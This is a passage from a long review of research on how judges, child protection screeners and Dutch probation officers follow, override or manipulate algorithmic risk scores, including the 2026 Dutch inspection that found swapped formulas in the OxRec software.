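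The flat diversion rate can hide large effects on individuals. The average sentence may stay the same even if judges lengthen some defendants' sentences because of high scores and shorten others' because of low ones.

Age explains part of the overruling. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges tended to be lenient with them anyway. Stevenson and Doleac point out that courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same burglary. A judge who spares the 19-year-old from prison for this reason is not disputing the score, so a more accurate tool would not change the decision.

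This also makes judges' mistakes harder to count. A researcher who assumes that judges care only about reoffending will count each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a prediction error. The problem is smaller for bail, where the law allows some judges to consider only the risks of flight and rearrest. That is partly why Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and later Ashesh Rambachan, used bail decisions to study judges' prediction errors.

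Other departures from the advice are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would deviate from it. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may be the cause. That is plausible, but prosecutors also influence sentences through plea bargains, and their bias would look the same in the records.

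Judges also used the scores less over time, which resembles the decline in Kentucky. In a simulation, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations, fewer people would have been in prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The increase in reoffending could be larger than estimated, because the simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

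### Grading the overrides

High rates of overruling do not show whether judges were right to overrule. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) sought to measure whether 62 bail judges were right when they did so. Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers used the random assignment of cases to address it.

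The researchers began by holding each judge's release rate fixed. A judge who released 70% of defendants should be compared with a court that released the 70% with the lowest scores. Both release the same number of people, so any difference in misconduct comes from whom they choose. Without this step, a strict judge would look better than a lenient tool because fewer of the judge's defendants were free to misbehave.

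They then had to estimate how much misconduct there would have been among that lowest-scoring 70%. The judge had jailed some of these defendants, but other judges had released similar ones. Here are some invented figures for the low-scoring group.

| Judge | Share of the low-scoring group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 16% |
| Moderate | 90% | 17% |
| Lenient | 95% | 17.5% |
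| Everyone released (estimated) | 100% | 18% |

Because the court assigned cases at random, the three judges saw the same mix of low-scoring people, so the rise from 16% to 17.5% reflects judges releasing more of the same group. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group, including the people whom no judge released. The estimate is most reliable when at least one judge releases nearly everyone, because the line then needs only a short extension.

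Finally, they compared this figure with the judge's own record. The judge's overrides raised misconduct by 3 percentage points compared with following the scores if 21% of the people the judge released missed court or committed an offence, and lowered it by 3 points if 15% did.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. Most did no better than they would have by overriding the same number of cases at random. The other 10% did better than the tool, and their decisions were also fairer.

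Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Angelova and colleagues tried to find out why by searching the case reports for facts that the tool did not use. These included race, whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state, any aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts helped a machine-learning model predict the better judges' decisions more accurately, but not the weaker judges'. The better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such people were not much more likely to misbehave.

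The better judges seem to have used *U*, the relevant facts missing from the data, while the others responded to noise. The two are hard to tell apart. For example, a judge could easily give a sensible-sounding reason for treating an out-of-state address as a sign that someone will flee. According to Albright's account of an earlier version of the study, judges also became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which is hard to justify as information about the person in front of them.

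The evidence about which facts mattered is only suggestive, since 10% of 62 judges is about six. The main result is stronger and is the best evidence that judges often lose accuracy by disregarding a score. It is compatible with the Dane County trial, in which the judge made fewer errors than the PSA would have, because the two studies made different comparisons. In Dane County, following the PSA would have meant setting cash bail more often than the judge did, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a tool that released the same number of people. Their measure of accuracy also covers only misconduct, so releasing a single mother with a high score to keep her children out of care would count against a judge.

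### The pooled studies

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies of what happened when courts and other agencies began using risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Viljoen's team found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a court used to incarcerate 40% of defendants, the odds were 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of 0.42, or a rate of about 30%. By the same calculation, an odds ratio of 0.85 would cut a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

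Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall from 40% to 30% would matter a great deal to the people who stayed out of jail. The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

Kentucky's House Bill 463 changed bail and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. A study that compared the jail population before and after the law would have attributed the effect of fewer arrests to the risk score, so Albright excluded the affected cases. States often adopt risk tools as part of reforms meant to reduce incarceration, so many before-and-after studies probably overstate the tools' effect.

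Spencer Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on whether risk tools had different effects on different racial and ethnic groups. They found little evidence of different effects, but also few good studies, so the finding is only weakly reassuring. The Kentucky estimates suggest one way reviewers could miss a disparity. Black defendants there also benefited from the recommendation, so researchers who looked only for harm would find none, even though the gap between Black and white defendants grew.

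### Disregard and deference

The available figures suggest that judges tend to disregard advice to be lenient. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND, adds to the figures from Kentucky and Virginia.

| Study | Advice | How often judges followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Release without money bail | 37% (median judge) |
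| Virginia | Diversion from incarceration | About 40% (median judge) |
| RAND | Release before trial | Below 40% for 15% of judges, above 70% for 22% of judges |

RAND found that judges who overruled the tool's advice often did so because they gave more weight than it did to a person's criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. These judges may be counting the record twice, like the lay people in Green and Chen's experiment.

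Judging by these figures and the results for the 62 bail judges, disregarding the tool is a more common problem than relying on it too much in the courts that researchers have studied. With automation bias, people would be expected to follow a tool too often, and more so as they got used to it. In Kentucky and Virginia, however, judges overruled the tool in most of the cases where it recommended leniency, and its influence declined over time.

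But most of this evidence concerns advice to be lenient. In Albright's model, judges have a reason to reject such advice because a mistaken release is visible, unlike a needless detention. By the same reasoning, judges would accept a high score more readily, since it helps to justify the harsher and safer choice. Consistent with this prediction, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports from interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts that they invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who ignores low scores and cites high ones would have a high override rate, even though the tool still made outcomes harsher or at least easier to defend.

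Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, who show no sign of over-reliance. The first claim is fairly accurate for overall rates, since Virginia's diversion rate hardly moved and pretrial release in Kentucky rose by 4 points among the defendants the law was meant to help. It is less accurate for individual decisions. Virginia's judges changed the sentences of people with high and low scores, and for a time the recommendation in Kentucky made decisions without money bail about 50% more common.

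The second half has less evidence behind it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite frequent overrides as evidence against automation bias, but a judge who overrules a tool in 60% of cases might still follow it blindly in some of the remaining 40%. They also report that judges who saw the PSA in Dane County followed it 70% of the time, but 70% was the agreement rate when judges did not see it.

A better test of over-reliance is to look at what judges do when the advice is wrong, as researchers in Allegheny County could when a fault produced false scores. None of the studies of risk scores in Kentucky or Virginia did this. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) did something close to this with sentencing guidelines, an older kind of advice in which officials use a worksheet to calculate a recommended sentence. Some worksheets contained arithmetical errors. According to Albright, recommendations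 that were too high or too low by mistake affected the sentences judges passed. Judges had no good reason to be influenced by these errors, since they contained no information about the defendant.

It is also unclear whether small effects are typical of risk tools in general. The Kentucky and Virginia tools and the PSA are all simple points systems from the United States, and judges could easily overrule them. David Hausman studied a risk tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers used to decide whom to detain. The release rate fell by half after the agency stopped the tool from recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall. The officers also worked for the agency that had changed the tool, and probably had less freedom than a judge to ignore it.

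## Interviews, observation and recorded meetings

Researchers have studied why people follow or reject risk scores by interviewing them, watching them at work and, in one county, analysing recordings of their meetings. These studies are small. They show what people do with a score in the minutes before they decide, but they cannot show whether the decisions were good.

### Forty-one recorded meetings

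*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of meetings where child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, screened reports. The meetings were part of the trial by Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues that the pandemic disrupted. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. The team could see a risk score for a randomly assigned subset of these reports.

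The score came from the Douglas County Decision Aide, which predicts the same outcome as the AFST on the same scale. It uses 460 predictors from child protection and public benefits records. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

If the teacher's report about the hungry boy had come to Douglas County, the team would have looked up the family's history, read the report and discussed what to do. The county told teams to open the score only after this first discussion, and then consider it in their final decision. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including less than three on the first discussion.

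The researchers grouped the workers' remarks into themes as they read the transcripts, rather than starting with a fixed list of categories. They did the whole analysis twice independently and used written notes to settle disagreements. They could tell speakers apart within a meeting, partly by their clothes, but could not track anyone from one meeting to the next. A few outspoken workers could therefore account for some of the patterns.

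### Reactions to the score

When the score agreed with the team's view, the workers said something like "makes sense" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question such a score.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated people. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so they opened the tool and found an 8, which didn't help them decide. A worker on another report called a 12 "a very neutral number". The teams had to decide whether to investigate, and they read a middling score as a maybe. But the chart beside the 8 showed the child's chance of removal as below 5%, which is low. That doesn't settle whether someone should visit, but it is informative. The teams could have agreed on a removal rate above which they would lean towards investigating, but they discussed the scores and never the percentages.

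Teams talked most about a score when it contradicted their judgment, and they usually looked for what was wrong with it. Many of their explanations were about the tool's reliance on the past. One team screened out a report that scored 19 because the family's recorded problems were old and the county had already investigated them. Other workers thought the tool gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. The remaining explanations were about context that the tool lacked. Teams defended four decisions to screen out by noting that the family was already in contact with a social worker or that the parents had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

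Some of these were good reasons, since the tool took no account of the new report. Others were based on a mistake about criminal records. The teams read parents' records as part of the family's history, and many workers wrongly assumed that the tool used them too. One worker thought a score was probably low because the family's only history was a single drink-driving charge, but that charge could not have affected the score.

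The teams also gave these explanations after they had decided. The explanations may still be true, since a team may well have known about the social worker from the start and screened out the report for that reason. But if the team that dismissed the score of 19 had wanted to investigate, it would probably have accepted the score without mentioning that the records were old. The workers seem to have used the tool's flaws more to defend their decisions than to work out when to trust it.

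The order of the meeting may have encouraged this. In Green and Chen's experiment, people predicted best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the score, and Douglas County asked its teams to do roughly the same. This kept the teams from anchoring on the score, but they already had a decision to defend when they saw it.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In both, a high score led to the investigation of a report that would otherwise have been screened out. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The other alleged sexual abuse, and the team had planned to screen it out because the county already had an open report about the child. When the score came up as 20, a worker said they were not comfortable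 with that plan, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the earlier report.

The researchers also found no significant association between the scores and decisions (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04). They take this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence of that. By a simple calculation, it is compatible with odds of investigation about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. A weak association also wouldn't prove that the tool made no difference. In Grimon and Mills's trial, decisions were hardly related to the score either, yet children whose teams could see it came to less harm.

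The workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, and may have wanted to show that they thought for themselves. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the workers censored themselves much, because they chatted freely about their private lives. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when the workers had received three hours of training and some admitted they had not read the materials. Workers with more practice might use the tool differently.

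### Guessing how the model works

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues studied screeners in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The screeners had used the AFST for about five years, but most still knew little about how it worked. The researchers interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors and watched staff make 21 screening recommendations or decisions with the tool. The interviewees were apparently the same people whom Cheng and colleagues describe, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

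The county publishes a lot about the AFST online but told its staff little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool behaved. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, as the Douglas County teams did, and discussed surprising results. Some ran the tool twice on the same report, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records affected the score. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason. A screener compared relying on the tool to religious faith.

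Many of their guesses were right, including that earlier reports and younger alleged victims raise the score. Staff also believed that larger families scored higher, which is only partly true, because more parents and alleged perpetrators raise the score but more children lower it. A screener who sees a 17 for a mother with five children and mentally subtracts a few points for family size is correcting in the wrong direction. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then saw it rise after adding new ones.

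Staff also knew things that were not in the model's data. In one case, a father's records seemed to have raised the score, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a visiting relative who might be dangerous. Screeners also recognised reports that separated parents had made against each other during a custody dispute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use *U* to denote such relevant information outside the data.

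A screener who overrides a score may therefore be using real knowledge of the family, a false theory about the model, or both. Telling staff which facts most affected each score would help them tell the two apart, but it would also make the scores easier to manipulate. The county said little for that reason, although staff had already begun to experiment with the inputs.

### Choices about the inputs

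Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, who studied how police and criminal courts received predictive tools, argued in 2021 that such tools move people's discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it. Data entry is a likely example, since a screener who can't easily reject a score may still have some control over what goes into it.

Kawakami and colleagues found signs of this in Allegheny County. Screeners choose a category for each allegation, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", and the choice can affect the score. One participant avoided entering too many allegations if they seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Whom screeners list matters too. One screener described a report about a mother who had no history with the agency. When staff added the father, who had children with other women and a long record through those families, the tool's recommendation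 became an automatic screen-in.

Suppose the hungry boy's mother has a former partner who sometimes stays the night. The household might score 18 if the screener lists him and 11 if not. A screener who thinks the man is irrelevant can leave him out instead of overriding the score. The database will then show that the screener agreed with an 11, and an auditor who checks only overrides will miss the case.

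How often screeners change inputs to steer the score is unknown. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners changing inputs mainly to learn how the tool behaves, and note that staff can't change much without making the record less accurate or complete. Their evidence shows that data entry leaves room for judgement, but not that screeners routinely use it to steer the score.

### What an override costs

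Formally, Allegheny County leaves the decision to its staff. In practice, a high score can make one of the two choices much more expensive.

Suppose the boy's household scores 18 and the screener thinks a visit is unnecessary because the grandmother has moved in. To screen the report out, the screener must persuade a supervisor to agree and write a justification. The office then counts the decision as an override. If the boy later comes to harm, the file will record that two people rejected a warning. Screening the report in involves none of this. If the visit proves needless, the burden falls on the family and on an investigator who never sees the score.

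Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. None of them knew of an official limit, but some felt that in certain months they had exceeded an unspoken one. A supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgement.

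The written justification added to the pressure. The developers had intended it to make people reflect and to let them report errors, but staff found it tedious and doubted anyone read it. Those who got a reply often felt it only explained why the score was right. Some stopped commenting. Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, which is the opposite of the trend among judges in Kentucky and Virginia.

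These are the staff's impressions, and the county says that supervisors regularly override the defaults. Managers have good reason to review overrides, since a careless one could leave a child in danger. But if an agency tracks only how often staff override high scores, and not whether they were right to, it gives them a reason to agree with a score even when they think it is wrong.

A screener who follows a score to avoid trouble may look like someone with automation bias, but may not trust the score at all. Training people to spot the tool's errors was the one remedy that worked in Skitka's experiment, but it would do little for a screener who has already spotted an error and feels unable to act on it. The agency would have to change how it reviews overrides.

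Supervisors also faced some pressure to screen reports out. Investigators complained to them about visits that seemed pointless, and the supervisors found it hard to explain decisions they had made because of a score the investigators couldn't see. While the researchers watched, one supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13, reasoning that caseworkers already had enough to do. The tool made no recommendation at that score, so the supervisor wasn't overriding one.

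Supervisors elsewhere may also see the tool differently from the people they supervise. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders at two county agencies and observed the tool in use seven times. Supervisors in particular valued the score as a source of accountability, and they opened it during team meetings. Practitioners said the scores could be hard to explain and did not always fit the report they were reviewing or the legal requirements. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a report "because of the score".

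### Judges who ignore the score

A judge usually has more freedom than a screener to disregard a score. Pennsylvania courts began using the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other officials in the state and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. According to *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, a critical commentary in The Regulatory Review, the tool predicts reconviction from fixed facts such as the defendant's gender, age and criminal history.

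A sentencing judge would normally know those facts already, so the tool may have added little, as seems to have been true of the PSA in Dane County. Another explanation, which Eiermann and colleagues draw from Brayne and Christin's work, is that professionals resist tools that threaten their expertise and autonomy, sometimes by openly discouraging their use and sometimes by being slow to use them. Eiermann and colleagues saw no such resistance among the Douglas County workers, and suggest this may be because caseworkers have a weaker position than judges and tend to leave the job sooner.

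Judges may also accept a score and still be unable to act on it. For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan also surveyed Virginia's judges. Strong majorities said that the risk of reoffending should count when they sentence eligible offenders, and that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. If a judge agrees that a man is low risk but no treatment programme in the county has a free place, the man may go to prison anyway. In the court's records, that judge looks the same as one who never read the score, though more programmes would help only in the first case.

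### What people notice about their own decisions

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services, at one site in the United States and three in the United Kingdom, to find out how common each way of using a tool was. Nine described combining the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five said the tool had no effect on their decisions, and one deferred to it. Some people fitted more than one description. Five of the 13 worked at sites where practitioners were not yet using the tool, so they could only say what they expected to do.

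Snow identified five conditions that were common among people who combined the tool with their own judgement:

- They understood roughly how the tool worked and which data it used.
- They acknowledged that human judgement has limits and biases.
- They thought the tool added something to their work.
- They had opportunities to suggest changes to it.
- Its output mostly matched their experience and expectations.

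The opposite tended to be true of people who ignored the tool. Snow considers agreement with the practitioner's own judgment a poor reason for using a tool, since a practitioner who trusts it only when it agrees will learn little from it. The Douglas County teams treated their tool similarly.

The conditions may be results as well as causes, because someone who likes a tool has more reason to learn about it. The evidence is most persuasive for the chance to suggest changes. Two practitioners with access to the same British dashboard both knew that its data were often out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result, and ignored the tool. The other had been part of a pilot project to improve the data, and used the dashboard to decide which children to discuss first, asking partner organisations for current information two weeks beforehand. The complaints about unanswered feedback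 in Allegheny County are consistent with this.

Snow found no link between experience and how people used the tools, but Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners' decisions tracked the AFST slightly more closely. These findings don't really conflict, because 13 interviews could hardly reveal such a small difference.

Combining a tool with one's own judgement isn't necessarily an improvement either. Snow gave participants an invented case of a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance. Snow also told them that a week earlier their office had dismissed a nearly identical case in which the child was being abused. Several said they would treat the boy more cautiously. Snow interprets this as a vivid memory distorting their judgement, and counts such biases in seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own judgement. But learning that a similar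 case went wrong is also a sensible reason for caution, as Snow partly concedes.

The larger difficulty is that people may not know how much a score affects their decisions. The practitioner whom Snow classed as deferring first said that the tool's warning flags would not guide her decision. When Snow then described a child who had five flags but had raised no concerns in the practitioner's own earlier contact, the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. A screener in Allegheny County told Kawakami and colleagues that the AFST had never changed any of the screener's recommendations. While the researchers watched, the same screener switched from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, and said "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory protocol.

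Both people underestimated the influence of a high score, and both moved towards investigating. Snow found nobody who would drop a case against their own judgement because of a low score. This is somewhat reassuring, but interviews are a poor way to detect that kind of reliance. A screener who gives in to a high score may remember disagreeing with it, but there is no disagreement to remember when a screener overlooks a danger because the tool did not flag it, which is the omission error in Skitka's experiments. A recording would not necessarily reveal the error either, because the team would see a low score, agree that it made sense and go on to the next report.

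## Audits and inspections of the tools

A screener or probation officer can ask whether a score fits the case, but usually can't tell whether the software calculated it correctly. Auditors sometimes can, depending on what they can see. Some have only a published description of the tool, others have the scores of thousands of people, and a few can read the program. The Dutch inspectors who examined OxRec, which the country's probation services used to estimate the risk of reoffending, read the program and questioned the people who worked with it.

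### The Dutch inspection

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). This was its first investigation of algorithms. Algorithms had already played a part in two Dutch scandals, over childcare benefits and checks on student grants, and the Inspectorate wanted to know whether the three probation organisations used theirs responsibly.

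Between January and October 2025, the inspectors read the source code, its version history and the training material, and obtained figures on how often officers used the tools. They interviewed directors, privacy officers, software staff, trainers and five probation officers. They then concentrated on the four algorithms that predict reoffending. Officers had to complete one of these, OxRec, for everyone they advised on. The other three were for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

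The inspectors found three faults in the services' OxRec software, all present since it was introduced in 2018. The most serious was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who were not in prison and the other on prisoners. As a result, it underestimated prisoners' risk and overestimated everyone else's.

The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Because the swap gave non-prisoners the prisoners' formula, these people happened to get the right one. If the services had repaired only the swap, they would have given them the wrong one.

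The remaining fault was small compared with the swap. The software gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 in the formula for general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571. In this kind of model, a weight *w* multiplies the predicted rate of reoffending by e^*w*, so drug misuse multiplied the rate by 1.67 instead of 1.77. By a simple calculation, a drug user who should have scored 36% would have scored 34% or 35%.

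### Two missing questions

The Dutch version left out two factors that were in the original model. The services dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination, and the developers dropped severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because they had no Dutch data on it.

Properly removing a question from a model requires recalculating the other weights, because each depends on the rest. The developers instead filled in the same answer for everybody. They gave each person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. They also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness.

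This is a reasonable way to estimate the average risk of a large group, but the Inspectorate objected to using it for individuals. An officer who knew that a client had psychosis had no way to enter it, so the score was lower than the original model would have given. The officer could still have allowed for the illness in the final judgement, but only if they knew that the score excluded it.

### What the 21% measures

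To estimate the combined effect of these problems, the inspectors generated every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each set twice, once as the developers had designed the model, with Dutch calibration, and once as the services' software did.

| Result across all combinations of answers | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
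| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The probability was always at least slightly wrong, but the band changed only when the error moved the probability across a cutoff. For general reoffending, "medium" runs from 30% to 49%. A man who scored 36% but should have scored 41% was still correctly rated medium, while one who scored 46% but should have scored 51% was rated medium instead of high. The two swapped formulas differ less for violence, so the errors there were smaller.

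The inspection's finding that the band changed in about 21% of combinations became its best-known result, though it was often repeated less precisely. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter, and an MP repeated that figure in parliament. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time.

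The simulation counts each combination of answers once, however rare it is, so none of these figures is a share of real people. A married woman with a high income who misuses drugs and has spent two years in prison counts as much as an unemployed young man with a short record, although officers probably see many more people like him.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. The question about time in prison has four possible answers, three of which mean at least six months. If the simulation used all four equally, three-quarters of its combinations described people who had served at least six months, whose risk the swap lowered. The software underestimated general reoffending in the same share of combinations. But the services also advise on suspects and on people with other sentences, whose risk the swap raised. Among real clients, overestimates could have been more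 common than in the simulation, and perhaps more common than underestimates. Most news reports said that OxRec had usually put the risk too low.

The simulation's standard of comparison is also odd. Its "correct" version of the model included migration background, which the Dutch probation services could not lawfully have used. Some of the 21% therefore measures the difference from a model they could not lawfully have adopted.

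The inspectors checked whether the software followed its formula, but they did not compare the scores with what people later did. The formula itself can be wrong about the people it is applied to. When the software gave a prisoner 34% and the formula would have given 39%, nobody knows which figure was closer to the truth.

### A Swedish model for Dutch clients

There were good reasons to doubt the formula even without the software faults. Its developers at the University of Oxford had trained it on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch services used it up to 2026, including on suspects who had not been convicted.

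Before the services adopted the tool, they asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The tool greatly overestimated how many would reoffend. The developers corrected this by lowering everybody's probability by the same factor, without retraining the model. This can correct the average prediction but has no effect on the AUC, which was 0.68 in the Dutch data, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

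Part of the drop may have come from differences in what the questions meant. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted voluntary work and looking after one's children. According to the Inspectorate, definitions differed for 11 of the 13 questions. The developers wrote in their 2019 validation study that such differences may have contributed to the weaker result.

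The developers measured an AUC of 0.68, which is ordinary for tools of this kind, using research data and their own formula. The version on officers' screens had the formulas the wrong way round, and nobody has published an AUC for it.

The inspectors found no software faults in the three tools for sexual offences, but they criticised the evidence behind them. Only one, STATIC-99R, had been tested on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002. The tools also showed officers a risk band without a probability. According to the developers of STATIC-99R, its "high" band starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending. OxRec's starts at 50% for general reoffending and 30% for violence. An officer who uses both could easily assume that "high" means the same risk in each.

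### How officers worked with the score

OxRec was one part of a longer assessment. The officer first gathered information on nine areas of the person's life, including housing, money, relationships and attitude, and then answered OxRec's 13 questions. Once the software displayed the result, the officer's next step was to enter a final judgement of the risk. The software automatically added the percentages and bands to the report.

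The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring in this order. Officers had thought about the case before they saw the score, which should have offered some protection. But unlike the most successful version of Green and Chen's experiment, the system did not make them record an estimate first, so the file would not show whether the score had changed their minds.

The training also encouraged officers to give weight to OxRec. Its written material described the tool as supporting their judgement, not replacing it, but a speaker in a training podcast told them not to brush OxRec aside because their own judgement was only as reliable as tossing a coin. That claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments on COMPAS, in which even lay people given seven facts about a defendant did clearly better than chance.

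According to the podcast, an officer who thought the risk was "medium" when OxRec gave "low" could check whether the percentage was only one or two points short of medium and adjust their judgement accordingly. It is sensible to look at the percentage as well as the band, since 29% and 30% are practically the same risk. But the software was off by about five points on average in the simulation, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

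The Inspectorate interviewed five officers, whose accounts varied. Some gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate and found that it saved them thinking and explaining. The score could be decisive in doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify their judgement in full and were free to depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are in a workforce that completes tens of thousands of assessments.

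The figures on use cover far more cases. In 2023 and 2024, officers completed OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and their final judgement matched its result in 78% of cases. The figure for the sexual offence tools was 82.1%. The Inspectorate acknowledged that it could not tell what officers would have concluded without OxRec. Much of this agreement might therefore have occurred anyway, as in Dane County.

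The agreement rate also doesn't show whether officers caught the errors. Suppose the software gave the wrong band in 210 of 1,000 real cases, and officers departed from the tool in 220. Those 220 cases could include all 210 errors or none of them.

A 2021 study by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tried to measure OxRec's influence more directly. According to the Inspectorate, the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the strongest links with officers' final judgement, and the score had the strongest link of all for violent reoffending. The researchers concluded that OxRec was not decisive overall. The links could mean that officers relied heavily on the score, or that they responded to some of the same facts that OxRec uses.

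### Why nobody noticed for seven years

In Allegheny County, a display fault led to scores that conflicted with family histories the screeners could look up. OxRec gave officers no such clue. They had entered the answers themselves, and the answers were right. The mistake lay in the calculation, and the software did not show them the weights or which answers had pushed the score up. (It did show the points for each answer in the sexual offence tools.)

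The results also looked plausible. An officer might have doubted a score of 5% for a man with ten convictions, but nobody can tell by looking at a man that his risk is 39% and not 34%. Officers couldn't learn this from experience either, because they often never find out whether a client reoffends. The services had introduced OxRec partly to make up for this missing feedback by telling officers what similar people had done. They described it as a "mirror" for professional judgement. If a wrong score differed from an officer's own estimate, the officer's training encouraged them to suspect their own judgement.

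Courts were even less likely to find the fault. Judges, prosecutors and defendants received the result in an appendix, with a probation officer's explanation. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that referred to OxRec, though the true number is probably higher because Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. All 97 referred to the tool's prediction of general reoffending, which the software faults distorted most. A few quoted the percentage, but a judge cannot tell from the percentage alone whether it was calculated correctly.

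The formula and its weights had been public since 2019, so a defence lawyer with a client's 13 answers could have worked out the score and compared it with the one in the report. But the lawyer would have needed a reason to suspect the software and some skill in statistics. Lawyers also had little incentive to look, because the swap had lowered many prisoners' scores and correcting it would have raised them.

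The services' own staff were best placed to find the fault. A programmer there could have exposed the swap in an afternoon by running a few invented cases through the software and comparing the results with the published formula. The Inspectorate found that the services had not tested the software well enough to detect the swap. No single person or department was responsible for the algorithms, knowledge about them was spread across three organisations, and nobody regularly checked whether OxRec still predicted well.

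### The warning about discrimination

As early as 2020, an outsider, the law professor Gijs van Dijck, pointed out that OxRec used a score for the person's neighbourhood. He argued that this could lead to indirect ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background.

Seena Fazel, who led the development of OxRec, replied that year in an article co-written with Maas and Legters. They pointed out that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity, and estimated that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted probabilities by only 0 to 2% on average. The minister for legal protection, Dekker (2020), similarly maintained in his answers to parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status and not by ethnicity.

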